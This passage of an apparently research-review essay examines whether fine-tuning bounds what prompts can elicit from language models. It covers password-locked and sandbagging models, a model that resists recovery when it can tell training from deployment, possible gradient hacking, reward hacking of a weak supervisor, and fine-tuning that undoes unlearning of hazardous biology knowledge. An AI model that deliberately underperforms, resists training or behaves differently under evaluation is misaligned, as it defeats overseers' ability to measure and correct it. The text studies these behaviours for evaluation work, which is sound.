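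RL recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques, provided that the weak model was good enough at the task. It did worse on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. RL generally failed when it started from a model that produced random tokens. RL often worked faster after some SFT on mediocre demonstrations, the order that Hubinger had recommended.

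Ryd and colleagues (2026) tested that order on a much larger model, with worse supervision. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that the researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. They then tried to recover its real performance on Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems. They had ten verified answers and otherwise relied on weaker models to write demonstrations or judge answers. GPT-4o-mini was the weak supervisor and Llama 3.1-8B the very weak one.

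| Training | Share of real performance recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| SFT on Llama 3.1-8B's answers | down to 40%, on mathematics |
| SFT on the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| RL alone | almost none in nearly all mathematics runs |
| SFT on a weak supervisor's answers, then RL | 88–99% |

RL failed here partly because the supervisor was weak. The model learned to write answers that convinced the supervisor, which raised its reward without improving its accuracy. When the researchers rewarded it only on the ten verified problems, it never tried the correct answers, so RL had nothing to reinforce. A round of SFT, even on poor demonstrations, disrupted the model's pattern of wrong answers enough that it produced some correct ones for RL to reinforce. This is why combining SFT and RL worked with Llama 3.1-8B as the supervisor.

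Training on ten correct answers worked about as well as the full two-stage procedure, so evaluators who can obtain ten correct answers may not need the full procedure. But the lower ends of these ranges are below 100%. If a model's real accuracy is 50% and training recovers 88% of it, the evaluator measures 44% and has to allow for the missing six percentage points.

These results also depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When it could, recovery with the very weak supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science, according to The Decoder. Evaluators should therefore use the same system settings, prompt formats and background information in training as in deployment.

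The bound would fail if a model successfully resisted training. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that this is hard for current models under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), citing researchers' failures to engineer models that resist tampering. But those failures don't rule out weights that resist fine-tuning, since the researchers' methods may not be good enough to find them. The argument also assumes that resisting training is at least as hard for a model as engineering that resistance is for researchers.

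The argument applies to supervised fine-tuning on examples like those in the test, but not to reinforcement learning. It also may not apply to a model that began to resist early in its main training run, because the engineers mostly work on models that have finished that run.

### A comparison in which prompts did better

Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models were not a fair test of prompting, because the researchers had made no special effort to stop clever prompts from unlocking them. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on models that were harder to unlock. Some were password-locked, and others were "circuit-broken", meaning that the experimenters had trained both their internal representations and their answers to differ when the password was missing.

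According to the summary of the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal values as it runs, could not. For writing code, though, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

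A later test on Mistral models of the same two types is less favourable to fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of prompt, five worked examples and a prefill, which is a short phrase at the start of the model's answer that commits it to giving the correct option. It also tested SFT, either on all the weights or on a small set of added weights (LoRA). "Instruct" models have had extra training to follow instructions, and ± gives the spread over five training runs.

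| Model | Prefill | Five examples | SFT, added weights | SFT, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.0% | 57.8% | 39.2 ± 11.9% | 28.2 ± 17.1% |
| Password-locked, instruct | 50.3% | 51.4% | 21.5 ± 11.0% | 17.8 ± 4.2% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8% | 26.8% | 55.2 ± 5.2% | 58.4 ± 2.3% |
| Circuit-broken, instruct | 25.4% | 28.1% | 34.0 ± 10.6% | 29.4 ± 10.7% |

The password-locked models scored far higher with a five-example prompt than they did on average after SFT, so an evaluator who took the SFT average as an upper bound would have been wrong.

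However, the training was not a best effort. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU and tuned every method on it. Le and colleagues, by contrast, used questions about hazardous knowledge to test the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. The training examples therefore probably didn't match the questions the models had learned to get wrong. There may also have been very few examples, since the main experiments in the same paper used only four.

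The data can't be the whole explanation. The same researchers trained a small adjustment to selected attention heads, which reached 52.3% on the base model and 51.6% on the instruct model with the same number of demonstrations. This method had some extra help, because they had used the prefill to choose the heads. Still, training on those examples could recover much of the ability that ordinary SFT missed.

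Fine-tuning on very few demonstrations can also give widely varying results. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to underperform and then tried to undo the effect. Full SFT on four demonstrations gave 63.6 ± 19.3% on MMLU, below the 73.0% reached with five worked examples. With sixteen demonstrations, it gave 73.8 ± 2.0%. An evaluator who did a single run with four demonstrations could easily have got a very low score, with no way of knowing it was a bad run.

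To estimate an upper bound, the evaluator should also do several runs, use separate questions to choose the best one, and report its score instead of the average. No single method scored highest on all four Mistral models, so the evaluator should also try prompts, including prompts for the fine-tuned model, and take the highest score from any method. This adds little work once the training is done, and it would have prevented the worst errors in the table.

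### Would an ability that nobody planted come out as easily?

Le and colleagues studied how the lock works in password-locked models by comparing the models' internal values with and without the password. They found a direction along which the two states differ. They then ran the models without the password and shifted the internal values along that direction in small steps towards the unlocked state. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply at a threshold somewhat past the halfway point, and then levelled off. The full shift recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, about as much as fine-tuning did.

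The lock is something like a switch, which helps explain why one demonstration can be enough. Gradient descent only needs to change the weights enough to flip the switch, not teach the model to write code. This would also explain why ordinary steering failed, if the added numbers were too small to cross the threshold. But not all locks are so simple. The same method failed on circuit-broken models, and it recovered only 44% on a locked Gemma-2-9B released by Hofstätter and colleagues.

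Training on bad answers can partly undo some fragile locks. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on a few answers from the weak model they had been taught to imitate. These answers contained no information about how to do better, yet accuracy rose on two of the four tasks. The rise was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, so it can't account for the main results. But it suggests that part of the recovery comes from disrupting the lock, which wouldn't help recover an ability that was never locked.

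To test whether fine-tuning can recover only abilities that earlier fine-tuning had hidden, they also trained tiny transformers, with 18 million weights, from scratch. The task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. When the password was absent, the training data treated 16 of the 32 functions as if they did nothing. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later, though the total was still small. This is reassuring, but looking up 32 functions is very different from an ability that a large model learns from ordinary text.

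Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which natural hidden abilities may differ from theirs:

- A locked model can follow a simple rule about the password, whereas a natural ability may depend on the context in much more complicated ways.
- The locked models imitated a weak model that had itself learned from good answers. This gave RL some partly correct attempts to reward, and a natural case might offer none.
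- The researchers had trained the models to be good at the task when the password was present. Good answers were therefore close to the surface, and a natural ability might be less "salient", so that training would need more examples to find it.

All of these differences make planted abilities easier to recover than natural ones. If weak demonstrations fail to recover a planted ability, they will probably do no better with a natural one that is harder to recover, but a single good demonstration that works on a planted ability may still fail on a natural one. The warnings about poor demonstrations and poor exploration are therefore safer to apply to natural abilities than the finding that one demonstration can be enough.

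Fine-tuning may recover abilities more easily in an ordinary model than in a locked one. Experimenters train a locked model to give bad answers, whereas an ordinary model may fail only because nobody has asked in the right way, and it may have nothing to unlearn. Greenblatt and colleagues still consider their results less informative about these unintended failures than about deliberate underperformance. Taylor and colleagues are cautious about deliberate underperformance too, since it may be harder to train away when it comes from a model's own goals or reasoning than when it comes from a password lock.

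Direct evidence from natural cases is scarce, because someone has to find the right prompt before anyone can know that something was hidden. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used one such case in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. An automated search had found prompts that made the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it hadn't. The same search found none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

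Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of each behaviour, updating only 5% of a small set of added weights. For the false claims about code, this reached 64% of the level they got by updating all the added weights, and for the other two behaviours it reached 0%. So a small amount of training brought out a behaviour that only a large search had found in an ordinary model, and did so far more readily than for the two behaviours the search had failed to find.

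However, these are behaviours, not abilities. Any fluent model can write an angry reply or a false claim, and the experiment measured how readily it would start. An evaluator needs to know whether training also brings out difficult abilities, such as writing a working cyberattack, that no prompt has yet elicited. Knowledge that developers have tried to remove from a model comes closer to that case, because nobody gave the model a password for it.

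## Do changes to the weights predict what later prompts achieve?

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model and leave everything else intact. The alternative, retraining from scratch without the dangerous documents, is impractical at the scale of modern models. *K-Bench* (2026) also counts as unlearning methods that intervene while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged, but these may suppress what the model writes without changing what it has stored.

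One method that does change the weights is gradient difference. It runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, and trains normally on other text to limit the damage. Another method, RMU, changes the weights so that text about a hazardous subject disturbs the model's internal values.

Unlearned models have two advantages over password-locked ones for testing an upper bound. Nobody has planted a prompt that works, so testers must look for one, as they would with a real product. Testers can also save copies at different stages of unlearning to get many models that suppress the same knowledge to different degrees. The original model's score still shows roughly how much can be recovered.

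Tests that use only prompts have given false reassurance about unlearning. Deeb and Roger (2024) recount in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that the unlearning method RMU held up well against many automated prompt searches, but people then broke it with handwritten prompts. Fine-tuning would be a useful safeguard if it could have revealed the weakness before those prompts existed.

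### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

Deeb and Roger explain removal with the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Imagine a second world in which the right answer is 1949 instead of 1948, and a model trained there. If unlearning removes the answer, the weights it leaves behind should differ between the two worlds only by chance. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

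where Y is the right answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

An evaluator who tries to estimate this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on the removed facts might simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger therefore chose facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. They applied unlearning to all of them, fine-tuned the model on four fifths, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model does much better than chance on that fifth, the answers must still be in the weights.

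They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, using 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. For facts from the model's original training, such as the dates of twentieth-century events, fine-tuning recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy whichever unlearning method they used. This figure is higher than the recovery formula for password-locked models would give, because it divides one accuracy by another without subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. For example, if the original model scores 80% on four-choice questions, a recovery of 88% means a score of about 70%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model has regained about 45 of the 55 points above guessing, or 83%.

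The exception was a set of random birth years for invented people, which the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before they could test unlearning. Recovery was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. A model that had never seen these birth years reached 31% accuracy after the same training, so there may have been almost nothing left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. But the facts may still have been in the model and training failed to recover them, which would count against using such training to set an upper bound.

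They also built a model that they knew still contained the facts after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays quickly brought it back to 83%. This recovered most of the hidden knowledge, but an evaluator who took 83% as the upper limit would have been 15 points too low.

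Deeb and Roger's experiments show that fine-tuning can recover knowledge after unlearning, but they didn't compare fine-tuning with prompting, so the results don't show that it recovers more than a prompt does.

### Fine-tuning against the best of five prompts

Che, Casper and colleagues made that comparison in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities* (2025). They used eight unlearning methods to suppress Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of hazardous biology and saved eight copies of the model as each method ran, which gave them 65 models including the original. They then tried 11 ways of recovering the knowledge and recorded how many points each added on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for such knowledge.

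Five of the 11 used only a prompt, which the researchers either found by automated search or wrote by hand. The other six were "model tampering": two changed the model's internal values, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. One of those three fine-tuned it on unrelated encyclopedia text, and the other two on biology text.

For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of the two biology fine-tunings with the best of the five prompts. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models. They used the better fine-tuning because training all the weights and training a small set of added weights worked well in different cases.

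Fine-tuning achieved this with little effort. Each automated prompt search used between 630 and 25,600 forward passes through the model, whereas Che and colleagues count at most 16 for each fine-tuning. A pass can cover many examples at once, so these counts measure computation only roughly. This is good evidence for the weak claim that the same effort gets more out of a model through fine-tuning than through prompts.

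Undoing the unlearning also took very little training. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning runs stayed within 16 steps and 128 examples, although their appendix lists some with 25 to 50 steps on 400 examples. For every unlearning method that had kept the model generally useful, at least one run reversed more than 30 points of the method's effect. A single step on 64 texts about *harmless* biology raised the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those texts can hardly have taught the model the hazardous material, so the knowledge must already have been there. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, likewise describes an RMU model that regained most of its hazardous abilities after fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples.

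### Prompts that the testers hadn't seen

An evaluator needs the bound to hold for prompts that other people will write later. Che and colleagues came close to testing this with a proprietary prompt method from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the method on 60 of the 65 models.

They ran a similar comparison on nine models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of which had safety training, but measured how often a model complied with harmful requests. They also included Cascade, a proprietary method from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation.

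| What the prompts had to overcome | Prompts | Did fine-tuning do at least as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | best of five known methods | on 64 of 65 models |
| Unlearning | the institute's own method | on 60 of 65 models |
| Safety training | best of five known methods | on 8 of 9 models |
| Safety training | Cascade, over several turns | not in general |

Cascade is a counterexample to the bound, at least for the small amounts of fine-tuning in this experiment. Models that were more vulnerable to fine-tuning were also more vulnerable to Cascade, so the fine-tuning results still helped to predict which models were vulnerable. The comparison measures willingness more than ability, but it gives reason to doubt a fine-tuning bound that has been tested only against single prompts.

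The count of 64 out of 65 also overstates the evidence, because all the models descend from one original and the eight copies for each unlearning method come from the same training run. It may be more realistic to treat the experiment as eight observations, one per method. Even if the bound had held for all eight methods, we could only say with 95% confidence that it fails for fewer than about 31% of new methods, since 0.69^8 is about 0.05.

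In an April 2025 talk, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper makes a much broader claim, that if a model has a harmful capability, fine-tuning is "just as good or better than any other way of eliciting it". He adds that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case for a model whose weights stay private. The claim about elicitation is too strong if it covers every fine-tuning run. Cascade is one exception. In another, reported by Niyigaba and colleagues, five worked examples in the prompt far outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on password-locked models. Casper's advice to use fine-tuning even on models that outsiders can only prompt doesn't depend on the broader claim.

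### A prediction is not a limit

Che and colleagues also tried to predict how well the best prompt would do, using a linear formula:

predicted gain from the best prompt = a + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + b₃g₃.

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the gains from three methods that an evaluator has already tried, and the researchers fitted a and the b's to their data. To simulate evaluating an unfamiliar model, they fitted the formula without any of the models from one unlearning method, then checked its predictions on those models.

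Che and colleagues measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With three prompt methods as inputs, R² was 0.77. When they could also choose tampering methods as inputs, it rose modestly to 0.82, so the unexplained variation fell from 23% to 18%. Tampering didn't consistently help predict how well prompts did on *average*. They think the experiment may understate the value of tampering, because the known prompt methods are unusually similar. The methods' results had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 across the models, and future methods may be less alike.

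That similarity weakens the case for the bound, though. If the known prompt methods exploit much the same weaknesses, beating all five is weaker evidence than beating five independent methods, and a new kind of method could do something that none of them does.

Deleting weights, changing internal values and fine-tuning on unrelated text were the tampering methods that best predicted prompt results, but they did not bound them. Fine-tuning on biology usually exceeded the prompts but followed their results less closely, likely in part because it recovered a lot from almost every model, including those on which prompts did badly.

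An evaluator who wants an upper limit from the formula has to add a margin, because the best prompt will do better than a fitted formula predicts about half the time. The most accurate sets of three methods had a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points. (The paper prints this as 0.0453%, but the figure makes sense only as a fraction of one.) If the errors follow a bell curve, and new models and prompts resemble the old ones, adding about 7.5 points would give a limit that holds 95% of the time.

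The fine-tuned score also needs a margin, and a count like 60 out of 65 isn't enough to set it because it doesn't show how far a prompt can beat fine-tuning. A one-point gap would matter little, but a 20-point gap could make a safe model dangerous.

### When a model is hard to retrain

Unlearning methods have changed since 2025, but fine-tuning still undoes them. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested new and older methods with 200 steps of fine-tuning, and none was robust. The most resistant method held up best against fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, but fine-tuning on related documents undid it. The paper replicates the finding that fine-tuning restores removed knowledge, but it does not repeat the comparison with unseen prompts.

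Two other papers from the same year retrained their models on the removed text itself. In *BLADE* (2026), this weakened the unlearning achieved by both the new method and its closest rival. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than older methods, but not as well as training a model without the unwanted data. Retraining on the removed text can teach the facts again, so a high score afterward doesn't prove that they were still in the weights.

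A low score after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the model might have become hard to train even though a prompt could still reach what it knows. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that models which relearned equally little of the removed material could differ substantially in how well they learned new tasks. The tamper-resistance method TAR, which Che and colleagues tested, may be an example of this problem. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised a TAR model's score by more than ten points, but the TAR models had also lost much of their general usefulness.

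An evaluator can check for this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on an unrelated task and seeing whether it learns as fast as the original. If it learns more slowly, its low score on the dangerous task shouldn't count as an upper bound.

The training settings also matter. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they got the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists sensitivity to such settings among the unsolved problems of these tests and calls exhaustive testing "computationally prohibitive". Anyone who reports that a model resisted fine-tuning should therefore say how many settings they tried.

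### Does the pattern hold for skills that nobody suppressed?

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) says the mechanism that makes unlearning easy to reverse "remains poorly understood". Without an explanation, we can't easily tell how widely the pattern holds. Che and colleagues found it for most of the known prompt methods they tried on suppressed knowledge in one small model. There are good reasons to expect it to be weaker for an ordinary skill.

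As with the password locks, some of the recovery may come from disrupting whatever blocks the knowledge, so the same 16 steps could do very little for a skill that nothing blocks. The original model's score is also a rough ceiling on what anyone can recover from an unlearned model, so when fine-tuning gets close to that score, prompts have little room to do better. A skill that nobody suppressed has no such ceiling, and a prompt may extend what the model can do by supplying documents or worked examples.

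WMDP-Bio also doesn't test much of what makes prompts useful. Its questions are multiple choice, so a prompt only has to steer the model towards the right option. In a long programming task, a prompt can make the model plan, check its work and try again, and a few steps of fine-tuning on short texts may not teach it to do any of these things.

Even within biology, the results didn't transfer well from one test to another. Che and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between models' scores on WMDP-Bio and on a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute. They then used the tampering results from WMDP-Bio to predict the part of the institute's scores that ordinary WMDP-Bio scores didn't explain, and most of the correlations were weak. An evaluator worried about a particular task should therefore fine-tune on that task, or one very close to it, and compare the result with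 the model's performance under prompts that let it work as it would in use.

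## When does a prompt do better than a fine-tuned version of the same model?

Prompts have more room to beat fine-tuning on ordinary skills than on suppressed knowledge. Researchers have reported several cases of this, but most of these comparisons change more than one thing at once.

A fair comparison uses two copies of the same weights, one with a good prompt and the other fine-tuned, and tests both on the same task with the same tools and inference budget. If a large model with a good prompt beats a smaller fine-tuned model, the larger model may simply be better.

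The developer also has to fine-tune competently, which means using suitable data, trying several settings and training until the score stops rising. Niyigaba and colleagues found that five worked examples beat SFT on password-locked models, but their comparison probably fails this condition, because the training questions didn't match the ones the models had learned to get wrong.

The competence condition could easily make the bound impossible to refute, because whenever a prompt does better than the fine-tuned model, someone can say that better training would have beaten the prompt. This defense should count only if someone names a specific improvement that the developer could have made without knowing that prompt.

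### School mathematics with GPT-3

One of the best-known examples doesn't meet these conditions. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-3, with 6 and 175 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems with written solutions. At test time, each model wrote one solution per problem, and only the final answer counted. The models often got the arithmetic wrong, so the researchers annotated the training solutions so that the models could use a calculator.

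About three months later, in January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt includes a few example problems with the reasoning written out before each answer, which leads the model to write out its own reasoning. With eight such examples, a Google model called PaLM did better on GSM8K than the fine-tuned GPT-3. But PaLM has 540 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3, and was trained on different data. Wei and colleagues also prompted models from the GPT-3 family, but OpenAI had apparently trained these further to follow instructions, so they didn't start from the same weights as the fine-tuned GPT-3 either.

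The GSM8K solutions used to fine-tune GPT-3 include intermediate steps, so fine-tuning probably didn't teach the model to skip them. A more likely explanation for the result is that people wrote those steps for other people, and may have left out some that the model needed.

The OpenAI researchers could have improved their fine-tuning by training GPT-3 on its own correct solutions instead of the human ones. They were already sampling many solutions per problem and checking the final answers to train a verifier, a second model that picks the best solution. We don't know whether this fine-tuning would have beaten the best prompt for the same weights, so this case is weak evidence either way.

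### Chess in two formats

Chapman uses an experiment with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to argue that a model's fine-tuned score in one prompt format doesn't bound its performance in another. Each prompt contained a chess game up to a random point, and the model had to give the next move. The positions came from about 6,800 games, mostly between people.

The prompts gave the game in one of two formats. In the block format, one message listed all the moves so far, as in a tournament record ("1. e4 e5 2. Nc3"). In the move-by-move format, each move was a separate message, alternating between the user and the model. Both formats contain the same information, and a human player would hardly notice the difference.

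Among the prompts that nearly always produced a well-formed move, Chapman found that the best led to illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. Small changes in wording had unexpected effects. Repeating the task after the game helped a lot, while adding examples of the correct output format made performance worse.

Chapman then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each prompt using best-of-N training, which trains the model on the best of several moves. Training removed most of the differences between prompts within the block format, and the five block-format copies often chose the same move. The copies trained on the move-by-move format still made more illegal moves, and they agreed with the trained block-format copies less often than the untrained model did when given the game as a block.

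The gap was less clear in the quality of the legal moves. Chapman measured quality by how much worse each move left the position than the chess program Stockfish's move would have. But he could compare models this way only on positions where all of them moved legally, which tended to leave out the positions where they made mistakes.

This shows that fine-tuning in an awkward format can give a misleadingly low score, but it isn't quite a case of a prompt beating training, because the main comparison is between two fine-tuned models. Another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, made illegal chess moves in about 0.1% of positions as White and 0.25% as Black, and none of the fine-tuned chat models matched it. But it has different weights, so it can't serve as a counterexample.

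Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, replied that the conclusion was too strong. He thought Chapman might not have trained enough, and asked how many samples and training runs Chapman had used and whether Chapman had searched over learning rates and the number of passes through the data. In the password experiments, fine-tuning had been "severely underpowered" with the wrong values for these settings. Roger also suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service trained only a very small set of added weights.

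Roger's other objection was that the result might be specific to chess. GPT-3.5 had probably learned from a huge number of games in the standard notation, so another format might make it play worse, much as GPT-4 does worse when writing in base64 (a way of encoding data as letters, digits and symbols). He thought the unusual format could plausibly need many more training examples, but a huge number would have surprised him.

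A second commenter agreed with Roger and blamed fine-tuning's general sensitivity to its settings and random seed, not the format. This explains random scatter better than it explains Chapman's results, which split exactly by format. Bad seeds would have affected copies in both formats. More plausibly, the same training settings were adequate for the familiar format and too weak for the other.

Better fine-tuning would probably have closed much of the gap, though nobody tested this. In chess, an even easier solution is to convert the game to standard notation before training, which a developer could think of without seeing the winning prompt. Chapman worried about less familiar tasks, such as the autonomous replication tests designed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nobody knows the best format for those, so a developer would have to fine-tune in several formats and take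 the highest score.

### Facts that a model can use only while reading them

A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" typically can't answer the question "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?", although it can if the sentence is in the prompt. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning with prompting using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and invented facts that the model couldn't already know. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents for 200 to 1,000 steps or put all or much of the set in the prompt. They then tested it on conclusions that followed from the documents but didn't appear in them.

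One dataset contained 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities. For group A, the name always came before the description, while group B had examples in both orders. In the test, the model saw the description of someone from group A and had to choose among four names. With the documents in its prompt, it was right almost every time, but after fine-tuning it was almost never right, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred the names it had learned to produce during training, so the group B examples had lowered its accuracy instead of teaching it to get from a description to a name for group A.

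Training on the sentence about Barrington raises

P(description | name),

but the test depends on

P(name | description).

Probability theory links the two, but gradient descent only has to improve the first, and nothing makes the network apply the link. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention can connect the description to the name next to it, whichever one the question asks for.

Lampinen and colleagues made up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" and asked whether glon were more or less dangerous than femp. Prompting did better than fine-tuning, but by less than with the celebrities. It had a large advantage on simple logical deductions. On a larger body of connected facts about 110 invented categories, prompting did better overall, but it helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the documents. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning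 beat prompting on some of the tests.

Given these results, a developer who fine-tunes a model on a set of documents and then tests it without them can't assume that the score bounds what a user could get by uploading the documents. The fine-tuned model had to answer without the text that the prompted model had in its context, and its training consisted mostly of reading the documents rather than practising the kind of question in the test. A fairer comparison, which Lampinen and colleagues didn't include, would be to train the model to answer such questions with the documents still in the prompt.

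They improved training on the documents alone by putting the documents in a prompt, asking a language model to write out what followed from them, and adding its conclusions to the training data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting on the celebrity test, and better in many of the other tests. This method restores the bound in those cases, and the developer doesn't need to know which questions users will ask. However, it covers only documents that the developer has, which excludes documents such as a user's unpublished laboratory protocol.

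### When rewriting the prompt beats reinforcement learning

The most direct challenge comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. GEPA is a program that improves a prompt by repeatedly asking a language model to rewrite it. Each round has four steps:

- The program runs the current prompt on three training problems.
- A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, their scores and written feedback, and proposes a new prompt.
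- If the new prompt does better on the same three problems, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set.
- It keeps every prompt that is the best so far on at least one validation problem, and picks one of these to rewrite next.

Keeping several prompts stops the search from getting stuck on small changes to one early success. The weights never change.

The researchers compared this with GRPO, a common RL method. For each training problem, GRPO samples a group of attempts, here 12, and gives attempt i the value

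A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and the others less likely. Both methods started with the same model, Qwen3 8B, and used the same software around it. GRPO always had 24,000 rollouts, each of which is one attempt at a problem, from start to score.

| Task | Unchanged model | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
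|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding the documents to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting help without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

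GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks, but two of its leads are too small to mean much. It led by less than one question out of about 120 on LiveBench-Math, and by about eight out of 294 on IFBench, which could easily be chance. Its leads on HotpotQA and HoVer, 57 and 41 questions out of 300, are far too large to be chance. GRPO won on AIME by nine correct answers out of 150, but those 150 answers covered only 30 different problems.

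The RL run may not have been competent. It raised the HotpotQA score by only one point and slightly lowered the IFBench score, so it hardly trained the model in those two cases. It had between 45 and 150 training problems per task (about 120 for LiveBench-Math), which suits a prompt optimiser better than RL. The researchers report that they tried several settings by hand and accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in the whole run, GRPO changed the weights only 25 times.

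The fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights, but that doesn't seem to explain GEPA's lead. The lead was similar when all the weights were trained on a simpler version of HoVer.

The two methods also learned from different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's feedback named the documents that the model still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. A reward that marks an attempt right or wrong carries at most one bit, whereas a sentence of feedback can carry hundreds. The model that rewrites GEPA's prompts is also instructed to include specialised facts about the task, so the final prompt can contain knowledge from the training data as well as advice.

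These results count against the weak claim, that the same effort gets more out of a model through fine-tuning than through prompts, at least if we measure effort in rollouts and the fine-tuning is RL. GEPA got more from 7,000 rollouts than GRPO did from 24,000. Agrawal and colleagues spent only $86 to optimise prompts for a commercial model, GPT-4.1 Mini, on all six tasks. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by nine points, so outsiders can do some of the search on a model they run themselves.

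### Does longer training reverse the result?

A follow-up by some of the same researchers found more in favour of training. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) state that optimising the prompt typically can't match the gains from updating the weights. GEPA's first author, Lakshya Agrawal, is also a joint first author of this paper. The team ran RL for up to 1,500 steps, or until it stopped improving, mostly on the same Qwen3 8B. They also tested alternating between a few RL steps and a new round of GEPA.

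They estimated where each method would level off by fitting a curve to its scores:

| Task | RL alone | RL and GEPA combined |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of code | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| HoVer-hard | 17.3% | 25.0% |

Tiwari and colleagues tested the trained weights and the new prompts separately to see where the gains came from. On HoVer-hard, the trained weights with the original prompt scored 11.6%, the new prompts with the original weights scored 10.6%, and both together scored 21.2%. In mathematics, almost all of the rise from 20.0% to 47.2% came from the weights.

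The prompts scored 10.6% on HoVer-hard, well below the 17.3% that RL was approaching on its own, so the bound holds there. The test is imperfect because GEPA wrote those prompts for the trained weights, and prompts written for the original weights might do better. The tasks also differ from those in the first GEPA paper, although HoVer-hard is related to one of them. The results are consistent with prompt search improving quickly and then leveling off, while RL improves slowly and ends higher. If so, a developer who stops RL early could get a score that a good prompt would beat.

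In one artificial task, the model had to find a path between two points in a network, and before training it almost never succeeded. With RL alone, its success rate stayed near zero for about 250 steps. With RL and GEPA together, it began to succeed after about 50 steps, because the written feedback showed where each path had gone wrong. The model solved only a few problems with the first prompts, but RL could then reinforce those successes. A developer who had used RL alone and stopped after 200 steps would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

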